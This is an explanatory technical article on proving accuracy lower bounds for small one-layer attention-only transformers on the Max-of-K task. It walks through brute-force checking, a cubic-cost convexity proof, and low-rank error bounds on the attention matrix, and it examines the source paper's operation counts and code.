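# Proving accuracy bounds for small attention-only transformers: what cheaper proofs cost in tightness

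## Checking every input

The accuracy of a neural network on a task is the share of inputs it answers correctly. People usually estimate that share from a sample of test cases. For a small enough network, they can instead compute a number from the network's weights and prove that the true accuracy is at least that high. This number is called an accuracy bound. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) compared 102 ways of computing one. The most obvious is to run the network on every possible input and count the correct answers.

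In the task, called Max-of-K, the network reads K integers and has to output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4 and the integers run from 0 to 63, so the vocabulary size v is 64. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, stripped down to one layer and one attention head. It represents each integer, or token, as a vector of width d = 32. The attention head mixes information from all four positions into the last one, the query token's position. The network then computes 64 scores, or logits, one for each possible answer, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences.

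### The algorithm and its one-line proof

There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. The brute-force algorithm goes through all of them, compares the network's answer with the true maximum each time, adds up the matches and divides by the number of sequences:

$$b = \frac{1}{v^K} \sum_{\mathbf{t}} \mathbb{1}\left[\operatorname{argmax}_i \mathcal{M}(\mathbf{t})_i = \max_i t_i\right]$$

Here **t** runs over all sequences, $\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{t})$ is the list of 64 logits, and the bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

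Every proof in the paper has two parts, one of which is nearly trivial in the case this section covers. The first part is the verifier computation, which takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a general argument that, for *any* weights, this number is at most the network's true accuracy. A proof about a particular network consists of the general argument plus a step-by-step record of the computation on that network's weights. The general argument has a fixed length, while the record grows with the number of operations in the computation, so Gross and colleagues use that number as the length of the proof.

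The general argument for brute force takes one line. Brute force computes accuracy directly from its definition, so the lower bound equals the true accuracy. Its normalized value, the bound divided by the true accuracy, is therefore exactly 1, and the same number is also an upper bound.

The 151 networks have an average accuracy of 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015. That average means roughly 13,400 wrong answers per network out of 16.8 million. The standard deviation is larger than the gap between the average and a perfect score, so the errors must be unevenly spread, with some networks well below the rest. The training sequences cover less than 2.5% of the input space, so nearly all the sequences checked were not used in training.

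### What the count costs

The published complexity of checking every input is O(v^(K+1) K d), which is the number of sequences, v^K, multiplied by the K·d·v operations in the largest step for each sequence. That step multiplies K vectors of width d by a matrix with v columns. The multiplications inside the attention head take on the order of K·d² operations, which is fewer because d is smaller than v, and comparing positions with one another takes K²·d, which is smaller still for short sequences.

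The number of operations in the brute-force proof grows exponentially with input length, because each added token can take any of 64 values. Going from four tokens to five raises the number of sequences from 16.8 million to 1.07 billion. Widening the network adds far less work, since the number of operations is only linear in d. Gross and colleagues chose K = 4 because it was the longest input for which they could feasibly run the proof. For K = 20, they estimated that it would take 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post from ARC, the research group that funded the work, also describes the brute-force proof as very long and its bound as the tightest possible.

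For K = 4, the paper reports 2^47 floating-point operations (FLOPs), or about 1.4 × 10^14. There are exactly 2^24 sequences, so this is 2^23, or about 8.4 million, operations per sequence to find the largest of four numbers. The figure is worth checking because the network has fewer than ten thousand weights, and a hand count of one forward pass, with a multiplication and an addition as two operations, gives far less.

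| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Turning four tokens into vectors, written as a matrix product | 16,384 |
| Query, key, value and output matrices of the attention head | 32,768 |
| Attention scores and the weighted mix | 2,048 |
| Logits at all four positions | 16,384 |
| Total | 67,584 (about 2^16) |

The softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to one, and a few vector additions require only hundreds more operations. An efficient program could also use fewer operations than the table lists, since it can look up a token's vector and needs logits only at the last position. By this count, the run should take about 2^40 operations, 128 times fewer than the paper reports.

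Gross and colleagues got their figure by running their code on "phantom tensors", arrays that have a shape but no contents, and tallying the operations that the shapes imply. They say they count matrix additions and multiplications in the obvious way, which does not explain a factor of 128. The excess does not look like a constant multiplier either. Their estimates imply that the number of operations per sequence grows about sixteenfold from K = 5 to K = 20, while the hand count grows between four- and fivefold. The computing budget does not settle which count is right. All the experiments together took less than 1,000 CPU-hours, and 151 runs of 2^47 operations would fit into that at about six billion operations a second, which an ordinary processor core can manage.

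The published figure is 2^47, and its difference from the hand count remains unexplained. The difference matters little for the ranking of the proofs. The published figure for the cubic proof, which checks only sequences with at most three distinct tokens, is 2^25, so even at 2^40 brute force would take more than thirty thousand times as much computation. The difference does matter for quoting the exact ratio between the two.

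### Real numbers and rounded ones

Even a complete count leaves a gap in the proof, because the paper's theorems concern exact real numbers, while the computer counted using 32-bit floating-point numbers. These keep about seven significant decimal digits and round after each operation.

Gross and colleagues explain that closing the gap requires two proved limits. The first, ε, limits how far the verifier's computation in floats can differ from the same computation in real numbers. The second, ε′, limits how far the network's accuracy in floats can differ from its accuracy in real numbers. Given both, the network that runs on the computer has an accuracy of at least b − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods for floating-point error analysis to be sufficient, but leave this to future work.

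Accuracy counts only right and wrong answers, so rounding error affects it only by changing which logit is highest. If rounding moves each logit by at most δ, it can change the answer only on sequences where the highest logit leads the second highest by less than 2δ. The error in the accuracy is therefore at most the share of sequences with so small a lead. The brute-force run could record the lead for every sequence, so the main missing piece would be a proof that δ bounds the rounding error in each logit.

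Near-ties should be rare, but a proof would have to count them. When the network attends to a token, that token's own logit gains on average about 22 more than the other logits do, which is far larger than an error in the seventh digit. Some sequences can still be close, because the networks give each token only about 3.4 times the attention of the token one smaller. In the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, for example, the maximum gets only about 53% of the attention, so its logit's lead can be small.

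Brute force is less exposed to the gap between floating-point and real arithmetic than any strategy that uses less compute, because its count is the accuracy of the floating-point program that ran. Someone who will run that program later, with the same arithmetic in the same order, doesn't need a result about real numbers. The proofs that use less compute depend on real arithmetic, since they multiply the weight matrices in a different order from the network and rely on algebraic identities that hold exactly only for real numbers.

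### Who has checked the proofs

The paper gives its general arguments as ordinary written mathematics, though the word "formal" in this literature can suggest that a proof assistant, a program that verifies each logical step, has accepted them. The paper's contribution notes credit Gross with writing up the formal proofs and a colleague, Louis Jaburi, with the text of one of the harder ones. An appendix on proof systems says that standard set theory, or the logic underlying the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, should be sufficient for the proofs, but it reports no check in either.

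A lack of expertise hardly explains this. Gross is on the development team of Coq, one of the main proof assistants, and helped verify encryption code for the HTTPS protocol during his PhD, according to the host's introduction to AXRP's episode *40* (2025). The paper's own term, "computer-assisted", is a better description, because people wrote the general argument and a computer calculated the number.

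For brute force, a machine check of the general argument would add almost nothing, since a reader can verify its one line by eye. It would add more for the cubic proof, whose argument depends on a chain of lemmas about what happens when two tokens swap places. With brute force, the reader has to trust the other half of the proof, the record of the computation. Gross and colleagues print no such records. At one byte per operation, a record of 2^47 operations would fill about 140 terabytes. In practice a reader relies on the published code and the numerical libraries it uses, or runs the count again.

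### What a complete list of answers is good for

The run yields more than one percentage. It yields a verdict on each of the 16.8 million sequences, and at one bit each those verdicts fit in two megabytes. Once they exist, the accuracy under any other distribution of inputs is a weighted sum:

$$\text{accuracy under } p = \sum_{\mathbf{t}} p(\mathbf{t})\, c(\mathbf{t})$$

where p(**t**) is the probability of a sequence and c(**t**) is 1 if the network got it right. Nobody has to run the network again.

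Checking every input is useful because the headline figure is calculated as if all sequences were equally likely, and a user's inputs may not be. The networks copy small numbers less reliably than large ones: for tokens below about 7, attending to a token does not always raise that token's own logit the most. Only 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences contain only numbers from 0 to 6, around one in seven thousand, so even complete failure on them would barely lower the average. But they could be a large share of the inputs for someone who uses only single digits. The list of verdicts gives the exact accuracy on these sequences.

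Checking every input also gives guarantees when the future inputs are only partly known. If no sequence turns up more than R times as often as under the uniform distribution, the error rate grows by at most a factor of R. For an average network, with an error rate of 0.0008, the accuracy is at least 92% when R = 100. Without a limit on R, an adversary can bring the accuracy to zero by repeatedly submitting any sequence from the list of failing sequences.

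Proofs that need less computation share some of this flexibility. They bound the accuracy on each group of inputs, so one can reweight the groups. Gross and colleagues warn that the resulting bound may be poor when the new distribution is far from uniform, because the proof may have used too little computation on the sequences that now matter. Checking every input avoids this problem because it establishes whether the model is right on each one.

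Brute force also requires no knowledge of how the network works, only its answer to each sequence. It would give an equally exact result for an untrained network, or for one that finds the maximum by a different method. The count therefore gives no information about the mechanism. Gross, in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the same project, proposes using the size of a formal proof to measure how detailed an understanding of the network is, and by that measure the brute-force proof reflects the least detailed understanding.

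Checking every input this way repeats work. Reordering the first three tokens doesn't change the correct answer and barely changes what these networks compute. Ignoring that order would leave about 2.9 million cases instead of 16.8 million. But position has a small effect on the logits, so a proof that skips the reorderings has to show that this effect never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

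## The cubic proof: checking only sequences with three distinct tokens

The cubic proof's verifier computation tests only pure sequences, which have at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the query token and one other. At K = 4, this reduces 16.8 million sequences to 178,816 cases. Ignoring the order of the first three tokens would alone cut the number of cases about sixfold. The rest of the reduction comes from ignoring most of the ways in which different tokens can occur together. In general, the number of cases is on the order of v³K, because there are v choices for each of the three tokens and up to K for the number of copies of the third.

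The sequence 40, 12, 7, 23 has four distinct tokens, so the computation doesn't check it. The general argument has to show that the network handles this sequence correctly if it passes the tests on sequences made from 40, 23 and 12 and on those made from 40, 23 and 7.

Gross explained on AXRP that he arrived at this design by first setting a limit on the length of the proof, for instance cubic in the vocabulary size, and then looking at how finely he could split the inputs within it. Each possible maximum is always a separate case, because the network receives each number as an unrelated symbol and nothing about 30 automatically carries over to 31. Within a cubic limit, he can also vary the query token and either one other input token or one possible wrong answer, but not both. Much of the accuracy that the proof loses comes from this limit.

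### Splitting the network into paths

The network has only one layer, so its 64 logits are a sum of contributions that one can write down separately:

$$\text{logits} = \text{EU}[t_q] + \sum_{i} \alpha_i \left(\text{EVOU}[t_i] + \text{PVOU}[i]\right)$$

Here $t_q$ is the query token and $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that position i receives. The first term is the direct path, which runs from the query token to the output without passing through the attention head. EU is a 64 × 64 table with a row for each query token and a column for each answer. EVOU has the same shape, and its row for a token lists what attending to that token adds to each logit. Each row of PVOU lists what attending to a position adds. EVOU and PVOU make up the OV circuit, the part of the head that determines what an attended token adds to the output.

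The QK circuit consists of two more tables, which determine the attention shares. EQKE gives the attention score between a query token and any other token, and EQKP gives the score between a query token and a position. The network adds the two scores, divides the sum by √d and applies the softmax.

Gross and colleagues include the average effect of position in the token tables, so EQKP and PVOU contain only each position's small deviation from that average. After division by √d, an entry of EQKP has an average size of 0.31, which changes a token's weight by about 36%. By comparison, the weights of neighbouring tokens differ by a factor of 3.4. When Gross and colleagues set EQKP to zero, the average accuracy changed only from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

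Once a program has multiplied out the tables, it needs only about 600 operations per sequence, mostly to add up four weighted rows of 64 numbers. Checking all 16.8 million sequences this way would give the exact accuracy after about 2^33 operations, compared with a hand count of 2^40 for running the network from scratch. But the number of operations would still grow exponentially with input length. To avoid this growth, a proof has to cover sequences that the program hasn't checked. The split into paths makes this possible because the tokens now interact only through the attention shares.

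### Why the obvious worst case proves nothing

Take one wrong answer, whose logit has to stay below the maximum's. For each token t, let $u_t$ be what attending to t adds to the wrong answer's logit, minus what it adds to the maximum's logit. A positive $u_t$ is bad. All the attended tokens together contribute the sequence score:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i u_{t_i}\, e^{a_{t_i}+b_i}}{\sum_i e^{a_{t_i}+b_i}}$$

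where $a_t$ and $b_i$ are the entries of EQKE and EQKP for the given query token, divided by √d. The score is a weighted average of the token values u, with the softmax supplying the weights. Leaving aside the direct path and the output from positions, the maximum beats the wrong answer exactly when s is negative.

A weighted average is at most its largest value, and it equals that value when all the weight is on it. So the simplest way to bound the score is to assume that all the attention goes to the worst token. This bound is valid for every sequence, but Gross and colleagues note that it gives an accuracy bound of 0%. If no attention goes to the maximum token, the network cannot copy the right answer from it.

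The assumption is too pessimistic because it lets the weights vary freely. In the network, each token has both a value and a weight, and the maximum token always receives some attention when it is in the sequence. The proof needs a better relaxation, meaning a simpler, larger set of cases that covers every real input. This set must keep each token's value tied to its weight and still be quick to check.

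### Two different tokens are never worse than two equal ones

The query token and every position that contains the maximum stay fixed, and the remaining tokens are called free. In an example with two free positions, the fixed positions all hold the maximum, with a combined weight of 9 and a value of −20. Token x has weight 3 and value 5, token y has weight 1 and value 8, and position has no effect.

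| Free tokens | Sum of weight × value | Sum of weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and x | −180 + 15 + 15 = −150 | 15 | −10 |
| x and y | −180 + 15 + 8 = −157 | 13 | −12.1 |
| y and y | −180 + 8 + 8 = −164 | 11 | −14.9 |

The mixed sequence's score lies between those of the two pure sequences. Token x is worse than y, even though its value is lower, because each x takes more attention away from the maximum than each y does. Checking only y, the token with the highest value, would miss the worst case.

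The mixed score lies between the pure ones for any choice of weights and values. Gross and colleagues prove this by multiplying out the fractions and comparing signs. A shorter argument starts from the fact that a weighted average exceeds some level L exactly when the sum of weight × (value − L) is positive. Call that sum the excess. Every position adds its own term to the excess, whatever the other positions contain. Put x at position i and y at position j, and write $p_i = e^{b_i}$ for the effect of position and $g_t = e^{a_t}(u_t - L)$ for the effect of the token. If F is the total from all other positions, then

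$$E_{xy} = F + p_i g_x + p_j g_y, \qquad E_{xx} = F + (p_i+p_j)\,g_x, \qquad E_{yy} = F + (p_i+p_j)\,g_y$$

and therefore

$$E_{xy} = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}\,E_{xx} + \frac{p_j}{p_i+p_j}\,E_{yy}$$

The excess of the mixture is a weighted average of the two pure excesses. In the table, where L = 0, −157 is the midpoint of −150 and −164. If L is instead the score of the mixed sequence, the mixture's excess is zero, so the two pure excesses have opposite signs or are both zero. One pure score is therefore at or above the mixed score, and the other is at or below it.

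The calculation extends to any number of free tokens. If the pure sequences made from each of them stay below the level at which the answer becomes wrong, so does every mixture of them. This is the part of Theorem 7 in the paper that the verifier computation needs, and it is why two tests on pure sequences can settle the case of 40, 12, 7, 23.

Which of two tokens is worse depends on the rest of the sequence. Removing the maximum from the example changes the scores to 5 for xx, 5.75 for xy and 8 for yy, so y is now worse. The switch happens at a score of 3.5, where the two tokens contribute equally to the excess. A single ranking of the tokens therefore doesn't work for every maximum and query token.

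Theorem 7 does give a formula for ranking them within a case, but the printed version has a stray exponential factor. The last lines of the proof of Lemma 9 give the correct form. Token x is worse than y when

$$W\left(e^{a_x}u_x - e^{a_y}u_y\right) - C\left(e^{a_x}-e^{a_y}\right) + f\,e^{a_x+a_y}\left(u_x-u_y\right) > 0$$

where W is the total weight of the fixed positions, C is their total weight × value, and f is the sum of $e^{b_i}$ over the free positions. In the example this is 9 × 7 + 180 × 2 − 2 × 3 × 3 = 405, which is positive, as it should be. The misprint does not affect the bound, since the verifier computation tests every candidate token and never uses the ranking.

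Gross and colleagues call the property convexity, and say they use the word only as a description. In ordinary convex optimization, a program searches for the worst case while it runs. Here, a general argument that holds for all possible weights narrows the search in advance to a short list of sequences that could be the worst. The verifier computation only has to evaluate that list on a particular network's weights.

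### The worst orders keep equal tokens together

The argument so far holds the order fixed. A pure sequence with two 40s and one 12 ahead of the query token can still have three different scores, depending on where the 12 is. Swapping the tokens at positions i and k changes the excess by

$$(p_i - p_k)\,(g_{t_k} - g_{t_i})$$

We can rank the positions before the query token by how much attention they attract. If the 12 is in the middle of this ranking with a 40 on either side, swapping it with one 40 raises the score and swapping it with the other lowers it, because only the sign of the first factor changes. (If the second factor is zero, neither swap has any effect.) So some order with the 12 at one end is always at least as bad. In general, the worst orders keep equal tokens next to each other in the ranking (Theorem 4 of the paper).

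Outside the query position, a pure sequence has at most two kinds of token, so only two orders can be the worst: the copies of the maximum occupy either the least attended positions or the most attended ones. The verifier tries both and keeps the worse result. At K = 4 this saves little, because it only reduces three possible placements to two. It saves much more on longer inputs. For example, nine copies of a token fit into 19 positions in 92,378 ways, but the verifier still checks only two of them.

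The proof handles PVOU, the output from positions, separately from the token values. If the two were added, an order could have a worse position output but a better use of the tokens, and the argument about swaps would fail. Gross and colleagues instead pessimize over PVOU, which means replacing a quantity they do not compute exactly with its worst possible value. They assume that the output from positions comes entirely from the worst position (Theorem 6). The same assumption gave a bound of 0% for tokens, but here it loosens the bound only a little because the entries of PVOU are so small.

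The resulting cases do not correspond to real inputs. According to a code comment in Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides of a talk on the project, the convexity argument requires a larger space in which attention to positions is independent of attention to tokens. A relaxed sequence can have 60% of its attention on the maximum for token outputs and 100% on the worst position for position outputs. Each part is at least as bad as in the real sequence, so the sum is a valid bound. Gross and colleagues mention a finer version that would take the fixed tokens into account, and say they skipped it because the positional contribution is so small.

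### A separate wrong answer for each token

Everything above concerns a single wrong answer, and there are 63 of them. Checking each one in every case would bring the cost back to the order of v⁴. The verifier computation therefore finds the worst wrong answer for each part of the sum separately. It does this once for the direct path and once for each token that receives attention. A case with at least one free token passes if

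$$D + \max_{\text{two orders}} \sum_i \alpha_i\, \hat{u}_{t_i} < 0$$

Here D is the largest lead that the direct path gives any wrong answer over the maximum, and $\hat{u}_t$ is the largest value, over all wrong answers, of $u_t$ plus the worst position output. The convexity argument works for any set of token values, including these. Comments in the Topos Institute code give the compute budget as the reason for taking the maxima separately.

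The test can fail a case the network gets right, because it adds the worst value from the attention head to the worst value from the direct path, even when they belong to different wrong answers. Suppose the attention head leaves wrong answer A behind the maximum by 1 and wrong answer B behind by 3, while the direct path adds nothing to A and 2 to B. Both answers end up 1 behind, so the network is right. But the test adds −1 from A to +2 from B, gets +1, and fails the case.

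Sequences with no free token avoid this loss. They contain only the maximum and the query token, and there are just 2,080 of them at K = 4, so the computation can add up all the parts for each wrong answer separately.

### From passed tests to a percentage

The verifier computation now has to turn passed tests into a number of sequences. Every sequence has one maximum m, one query token q and some number c of free tokens, so these three numbers sort all the sequences into groups that do not overlap. Within a group, the computation tests each token smaller than m as a candidate for the free token. If n candidates pass, it counts

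$$\binom{K-1}{c}\, n^c$$

sequences as correct. The binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose the positions of the free tokens, and $n^c$ is the number of ways to fill those positions with candidates that passed. Theorem 11 in the paper says that the sum over all groups, divided by v^K, is at most the network's true accuracy.

If the maximum is 10, the query token is 5 and two tokens are free, the candidates for the free tokens are the ten numbers from 0 to 9. The 10 can go in any of the three positions before the query token, and the free tokens fill the other two. The computation counts all 3 × 10² = 300 sequences if every candidate passes, and 3 × 9² = 243 if one fails.

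The single failure removes 57 sequences from the count, but only three of them contain the failed candidate twice. The other 54 contain it once, next to a candidate that passed, and the network may well be right on them. In the earlier example, if the maximum had a weight of 1.3 instead of 9, the score would be +0.5 for xx, −0.6 for xy and −3.0 for yy. The test would fail x, so xy would not be counted even though its score is on the right side of zero. Testing each pair of free tokens would recover such sequences, but it would add a fourth factor of v to the amount of computation.

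The loss grows with the number of free tokens. If one of ten candidates fails, that removes 10% of the group with one free token, 19% with two and 27% with three. The loss shrinks as the maximum grows, because larger maxima have more candidates. With a maximum of 60 and two free tokens, one failure removes about 3% of the group. The loss is largest for small maxima, but few sequences have them.

For the groups without free tokens, the formula contains n⁰, and the paper sets 0⁰ to 0 so that a group that fails its test adds nothing to the bound. The code in the Topos Institute slides instead counts all 2,080 sequences in these groups as correct, regardless of their test results. Its output is therefore not a lower bound for every possible network, and a proof assistant would have rejected the claim that it is. If the published figures came from that version, they could be too high by at most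 2,080 in 16.8 million, or 0.00012, which is negligible compared with the differences between networks.

The same method can produce other kinds of guarantee. Each test returns a margin as well as a pass or a fail, and Gross and colleagues explain that combining the margins would bound the log-loss, which also takes the network's confidence into account. The theorems limit the score from below as well as from above, so swapping minima and maxima should give an upper bound on accuracy, though the paper reports only lower bounds. Gross and colleagues also say the convexity theorems apply much more generally to tasks where a network has to retrieve one element of its input.

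### Where v³K² comes from

The counting loop goes through every maximum, every query token and every possible number of free tokens, which makes O(v²K) groups. Each group has up to v candidates, so there are O(v³K) tests. Each test computes a softmax over K positions and adds up K terms, which takes O(K) operations, so the total is O(v³K²).

The total stays that low only if no test has to do anything that takes v operations, such as multiplying matrices or searching through the wrong answers. The verifier computation does all such work in advance and stores the results:

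| Stored quantity | Depends on | Order of cost |
|---|---|---|
| The five tables EQKE, EQKP, EVOU, PVOU and EU | the weights alone | v²d, which is less than v³ |
| Positions ranked by attention | query token | vK log K |
| Worst wrong answer for the direct path | maximum, query token | v³ |
| Worst wrong answer for an attended token | maximum, attended token | v³ |

The last two rows show why choosing the wrong answers separately keeps the proof cubic. Each stored value depends on two tokens and is found by searching over v answers, so finding them all takes v³ steps. A joint search would have to check v answers for every combination of maximum, query token and free token, which would take v⁴ steps. The groups without free tokens involve only two tokens, so a joint search there takes only v³ steps.

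For K = 4, Gross and colleagues report about 2^25 operations, or 34 million. At these sizes v³K² is exactly 2^22. The reported count is about eight times that, which is plausible for two orders and a few arithmetic steps per position. For brute force, the hand count is also eight times the value of its formula, but the published count is about a thousand times that value.

Having fewer cases accounts for only a factor of 94 in the roughly 33,000-fold reduction in operations from the hand count. The rest comes from each case needing about 190 operations on average instead of nearly 68,000, because the computation looks up stored numbers where the network multiplies vectors by matrices.

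Gross told AXRP that running the network on every input at K = 4 takes a minute or a minute and a half, so the saving has little practical value there. It grows with sequence length, since adding a fifth token multiplies the computation by about 1.6 for the cubic proof and by 80 for brute force.

### What the bound loses at K = 4

Across the 151 networks, the cubic proof gives an average accuracy bound of 0.9531 (standard deviation 0.0087). The true average accuracy is 0.9992, so the normalized bound is about 0.954. For comparison, 2^25 operations would run the network from scratch on only about 500 sequences, which would certify an accuracy of 0.003%.

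The proof leaves about 787,000 sequences per network uncounted. For every real error, it fails to count some 58 correct answers.

The counting rule helps explain the size of this loss. If exactly one candidate failed in every group with free tokens and everything else passed, the rule would give a bound of 0.9539, almost the same as the reported average. The candidate most likely to fail is the token just below the maximum, since it draws the most attention away from the maximum. Rough figures from the paper support this. An attended token's own logit leads by 22 on average, and with that lead the maximum should need a little over half of the attention to outweigh one other token. But the test compares the maximum's logit with the highest logit among all wrong answers, and in the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, that lead can be as small as 7 in ordinary cases. With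 a lead of 7 for the maximum and 22 for the other token, the maximum needs 76% of the attention.

In a sequence with one copy of the maximum, two free tokens one below it and a much smaller query token, the maximum gets about 63% of the attention. That is enough for the model to answer correctly but too little to pass the test. If the free tokens are two below the maximum, it gets about 85% and passes. Judging by these figures, the sequences that the proof fails to certify are mostly those with a token one below the maximum. Subcubic proofs, which avoid all steps of order v³, leave such sequences out from the start by requiring a minimum gap between the maximum and every smaller token.

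This estimate relies on averages and on a lead near the low end of its usual range. Gross and colleagues do not publish a breakdown of the loss by candidate or cause, so the close match with 0.9539 may be partly luck. Failures could also be spread unevenly, with several in groups where the network copies small tokens badly and none in many others. The dependence on the number of free tokens is more certain because it follows from the counting rule alone. Each failed candidate removes a larger share of a group with more free tokens. This dependence is consistent with the lower bounds on longer inputs, such as the average of 0.884 at K = 20.

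## Replacing the attention matrix by a rank-one approximation

A subcubic proof sets a gap for each combination of maximum, query token and number of free tokens, and treats all tokens at least that far below the maximum as a single case. It tests that case once and doesn't count sequences in which a smaller token is closer to the maximum than the gap allows. This removes the steps of order v³, so multiplying the weight matrices into tables becomes one of the largest remaining computations. EQKE, the table of attention scores, is the product of four matrices: the embeddings of the query tokens (64 × 32), the query matrix and the key matrix (32 × 32 each), and the embeddings of the attended tokens (32 × 64). The last multiplication alone takes v²d = 131,072 steps, 32 for each of the 4,096 pairs of tokens.

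The verifier computation can skip that multiplication because the scores in the table barely depend on the query token and rise steadily with the size of the attended token. Such a table is close to rank one, meaning it is nearly the product of one column and one row. The column has 64 numbers, one for each query token, and the row has 64, one for each attended token, so 128 numbers replace the table's 4,096. Multiplying a query token's number by an attended token's number gives their approximate score.

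A singular value decomposition (SVD) measures how close the table is to rank one by writing it as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size, whose sizes are called its singular values. In the network trained from random seed 123, which Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the first singular value of EQKE is just over 7,440 and the second is just under 15. Gross told AXRP that, as far as he remembers, replacing the table with its rank-one part even improves the network's performance.

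By ordinary experimental standards, then, the rest of the table does nothing useful. But a proof has to cover the network's actual weights, so the verifier computation must show that the rest is too small to change the answers, without doing the multiplication it is meant to avoid.

### From an error bound to a larger gap

Write EQKE = R + N, where R is the part that is cheap to compute exactly and N is the error. The softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores for one query token, so only differences within a row of N matter. If no two entries in row q of N differ by more than $\varepsilon_q$, then for a maximum m and a smaller token t

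$$\text{EQKE}[q,m]-\text{EQKE}[q,t]\;\ge\;R[q,m]-R[q,t]-\varepsilon_q$$

This holds for any choice of R, so the proof doesn't depend on finding the best one. An SVD is a good way to find an R that leaves a small error. A poor choice only makes $\varepsilon_q$ larger and the accuracy bound weaker.

The error is easiest to judge in steps of token size. When the attended token grows by one, its score rises by about 7 on average (1.236 after division by √32). All error figures here use the undivided scale. A token g steps below the maximum therefore scores about 7g lower in R, but the verifier computation guarantees a difference of only 7g − ε. If ε is 14, a token two steps below the maximum might receive as much attention as the maximum, and the gap has to grow by about two steps to restore the lost margin.

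A larger gap excludes more sequences. If the same gap g applied everywhere and every test passed, the proof would count (65 − g)⁴ + g − 1 of the 64⁴ sequences. That is 77% for a gap of 5, 72% for a gap of 6 and 32% for a gap of 17.

The simplest choice for R is the first component of EQKE alone. The second singular value, about 15, then still allows a difference of about 21, or three steps, within a row. Gross and colleagues get a smaller error by splitting the four factors separately. They split each embedding matrix into the part along its main direction, the next largest component and a remainder, and each query and key matrix into one component and a remainder. Multiplying these out gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. Of these, 35 contain at least one rank-one factor and take little compute to calculate exactly. Only the product of the four remainders goes into N.

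### Bounds on one error, from 1.85 to 2,732

For seed 123, the largest difference within any row of N is about 1.85, a quarter of a step. Finding that number takes the full multiplication. Cheaper methods give valid bounds on the same error, but most of them are much looser:

| Method | Bound | In token steps | Order of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out and compare entries | 1.85 | 0.26 | v²d |
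| Multiply out and double the largest entry | 2.0 | 0.3 | v²d |
| Max row-diff trick, used once | 5.67 | 0.8 | vd² |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 | vd² |
| Largest singular values of the four factors | 43 | 6 | vd² |
| Max row-diff trick, used at every multiplication | 97 | 14 | vd |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors | 2,732 | 390 | vd |

The singular-value bounds use a matrix's largest singular value to limit how much two entries in the same row can differ. That difference equals the row times a vector with a 1 in one place, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. The vector has length √2, and multiplying by a matrix can stretch a vector by at most the matrix's largest singular value. For N, that value is just under 7.6, so no two entries in a row differ by more than 7.6 × √2, or about 10.7. An SVD routine that uses the low rank of N can find the largest singular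 value from N's factors without computing every entry of N.

The bound of 10.7 is still almost six times the true value. A matrix reaches this bound only if its largest component is concentrated on one query token and two attended tokens, but this network's error is spread over the whole table.

One can also multiply the largest singular values of the four factors, which are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, which gives a bound of about 43. At six steps, the error is now large enough that the proof fails for a considerable share of the sequences.

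Frobenius norms take even less computation. A matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so computing it takes one pass through the entries, and it is never smaller than the largest singular value. The norms of the four factors are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. Their product is 1,932, and multiplying by √2 gives 2,732. This bound is valid, but the actual value is 1.85, and the bound amounts to 390 steps in a vocabulary of 64, so no gap could make up for it.

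### The max row-diff trick

The method that Gross and colleagues rely on most bounds the differences within a row of a product AB without computing the product. Call the largest entry of a row minus its smallest entry the row's spread. Then for every row r,

$$\max_{i,j}\left[(AB)_{ri}-(AB)_{rj}\right]\;\le\;\sum_k |A_{rk}|\,\left(\max_i B_{ki}-\min_i B_{ki}\right)$$

The spread of a row of AB is at most a weighted sum of the spreads of B's rows, where the weights are the absolute values of the entries in the corresponding row of A.

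For the proof, write the difference on the left as a sum over k:

$$(AB)_{ri}-(AB)_{rj}=\sum_k A_{rk}\,(B_{ki}-B_{kj})$$

The difference $B_{ki}-B_{kj}$ lies between minus the spread of row k and plus that spread. Each term of the sum is therefore at most $|A_{rk}|$ times the spread, whatever the sign of $A_{rk}$. Adding up these limits gives the right-hand side, which doesn't depend on i or j, so it also limits the largest difference. ∎

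The inequality loses precision because it allows a different i and j for each term. Suppose A has the single row (1, 1). If the rows of B are (3, 0) and (3, 0), the product is (6, 0), with a spread of 6, and the trick also gives 6. If the rows of B are (3, 0) and (0, 3), the product is (3, 3), with a spread of 0, but the trick still gives 6 because it adds the spreads of the two rows without accounting for how their variations cancel.

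With four matrices, the bound depends on how many of them one multiplies before using the trick. Multiplying the first three gives a 64 × 32 matrix and takes on the order of vd² steps. Using the trick only on the last multiplication then gives a bound of 7.94 for seed 123, lower than the 10.7 from the SVD. Removing the first two singular components from all four factors beforehand lowers it to 5.67. This is less than one token step, so the faster computation should raise the gap by at most one. Gross and colleagues also use a mean+diff trick, which separates a quantity's average from its variation. Removing the average row in the same way barely helps (5.66), because removing the leading components has already taken out most of what the rows share.

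One can also apply the trick recursively and never multiply two matrices together. Start with the list of 32 spreads of the last matrix, then multiply it by the absolute values of the key matrix, the query matrix and the query-token embeddings, in that order. This takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with 229,376 for the full product of the four matrices. The work is proportional to the number of weights, which is about the minimum for a proof that uses every weight. But the bound rises to 97, or 14 steps.

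### Why the errors compound

Topos Institute (2024) lists four of these values, from 1.8 to 97, under the heading "Compounding errors from lack of structure". The four remainders look like noise. Their entries are close to normally distributed, and no direction stands out much once the leading components are removed. Positive and negative terms in noise mostly cancel when added. The recursive bound loses that cancellation at every multiplication because it replaces each sum with the sum of the absolute values.

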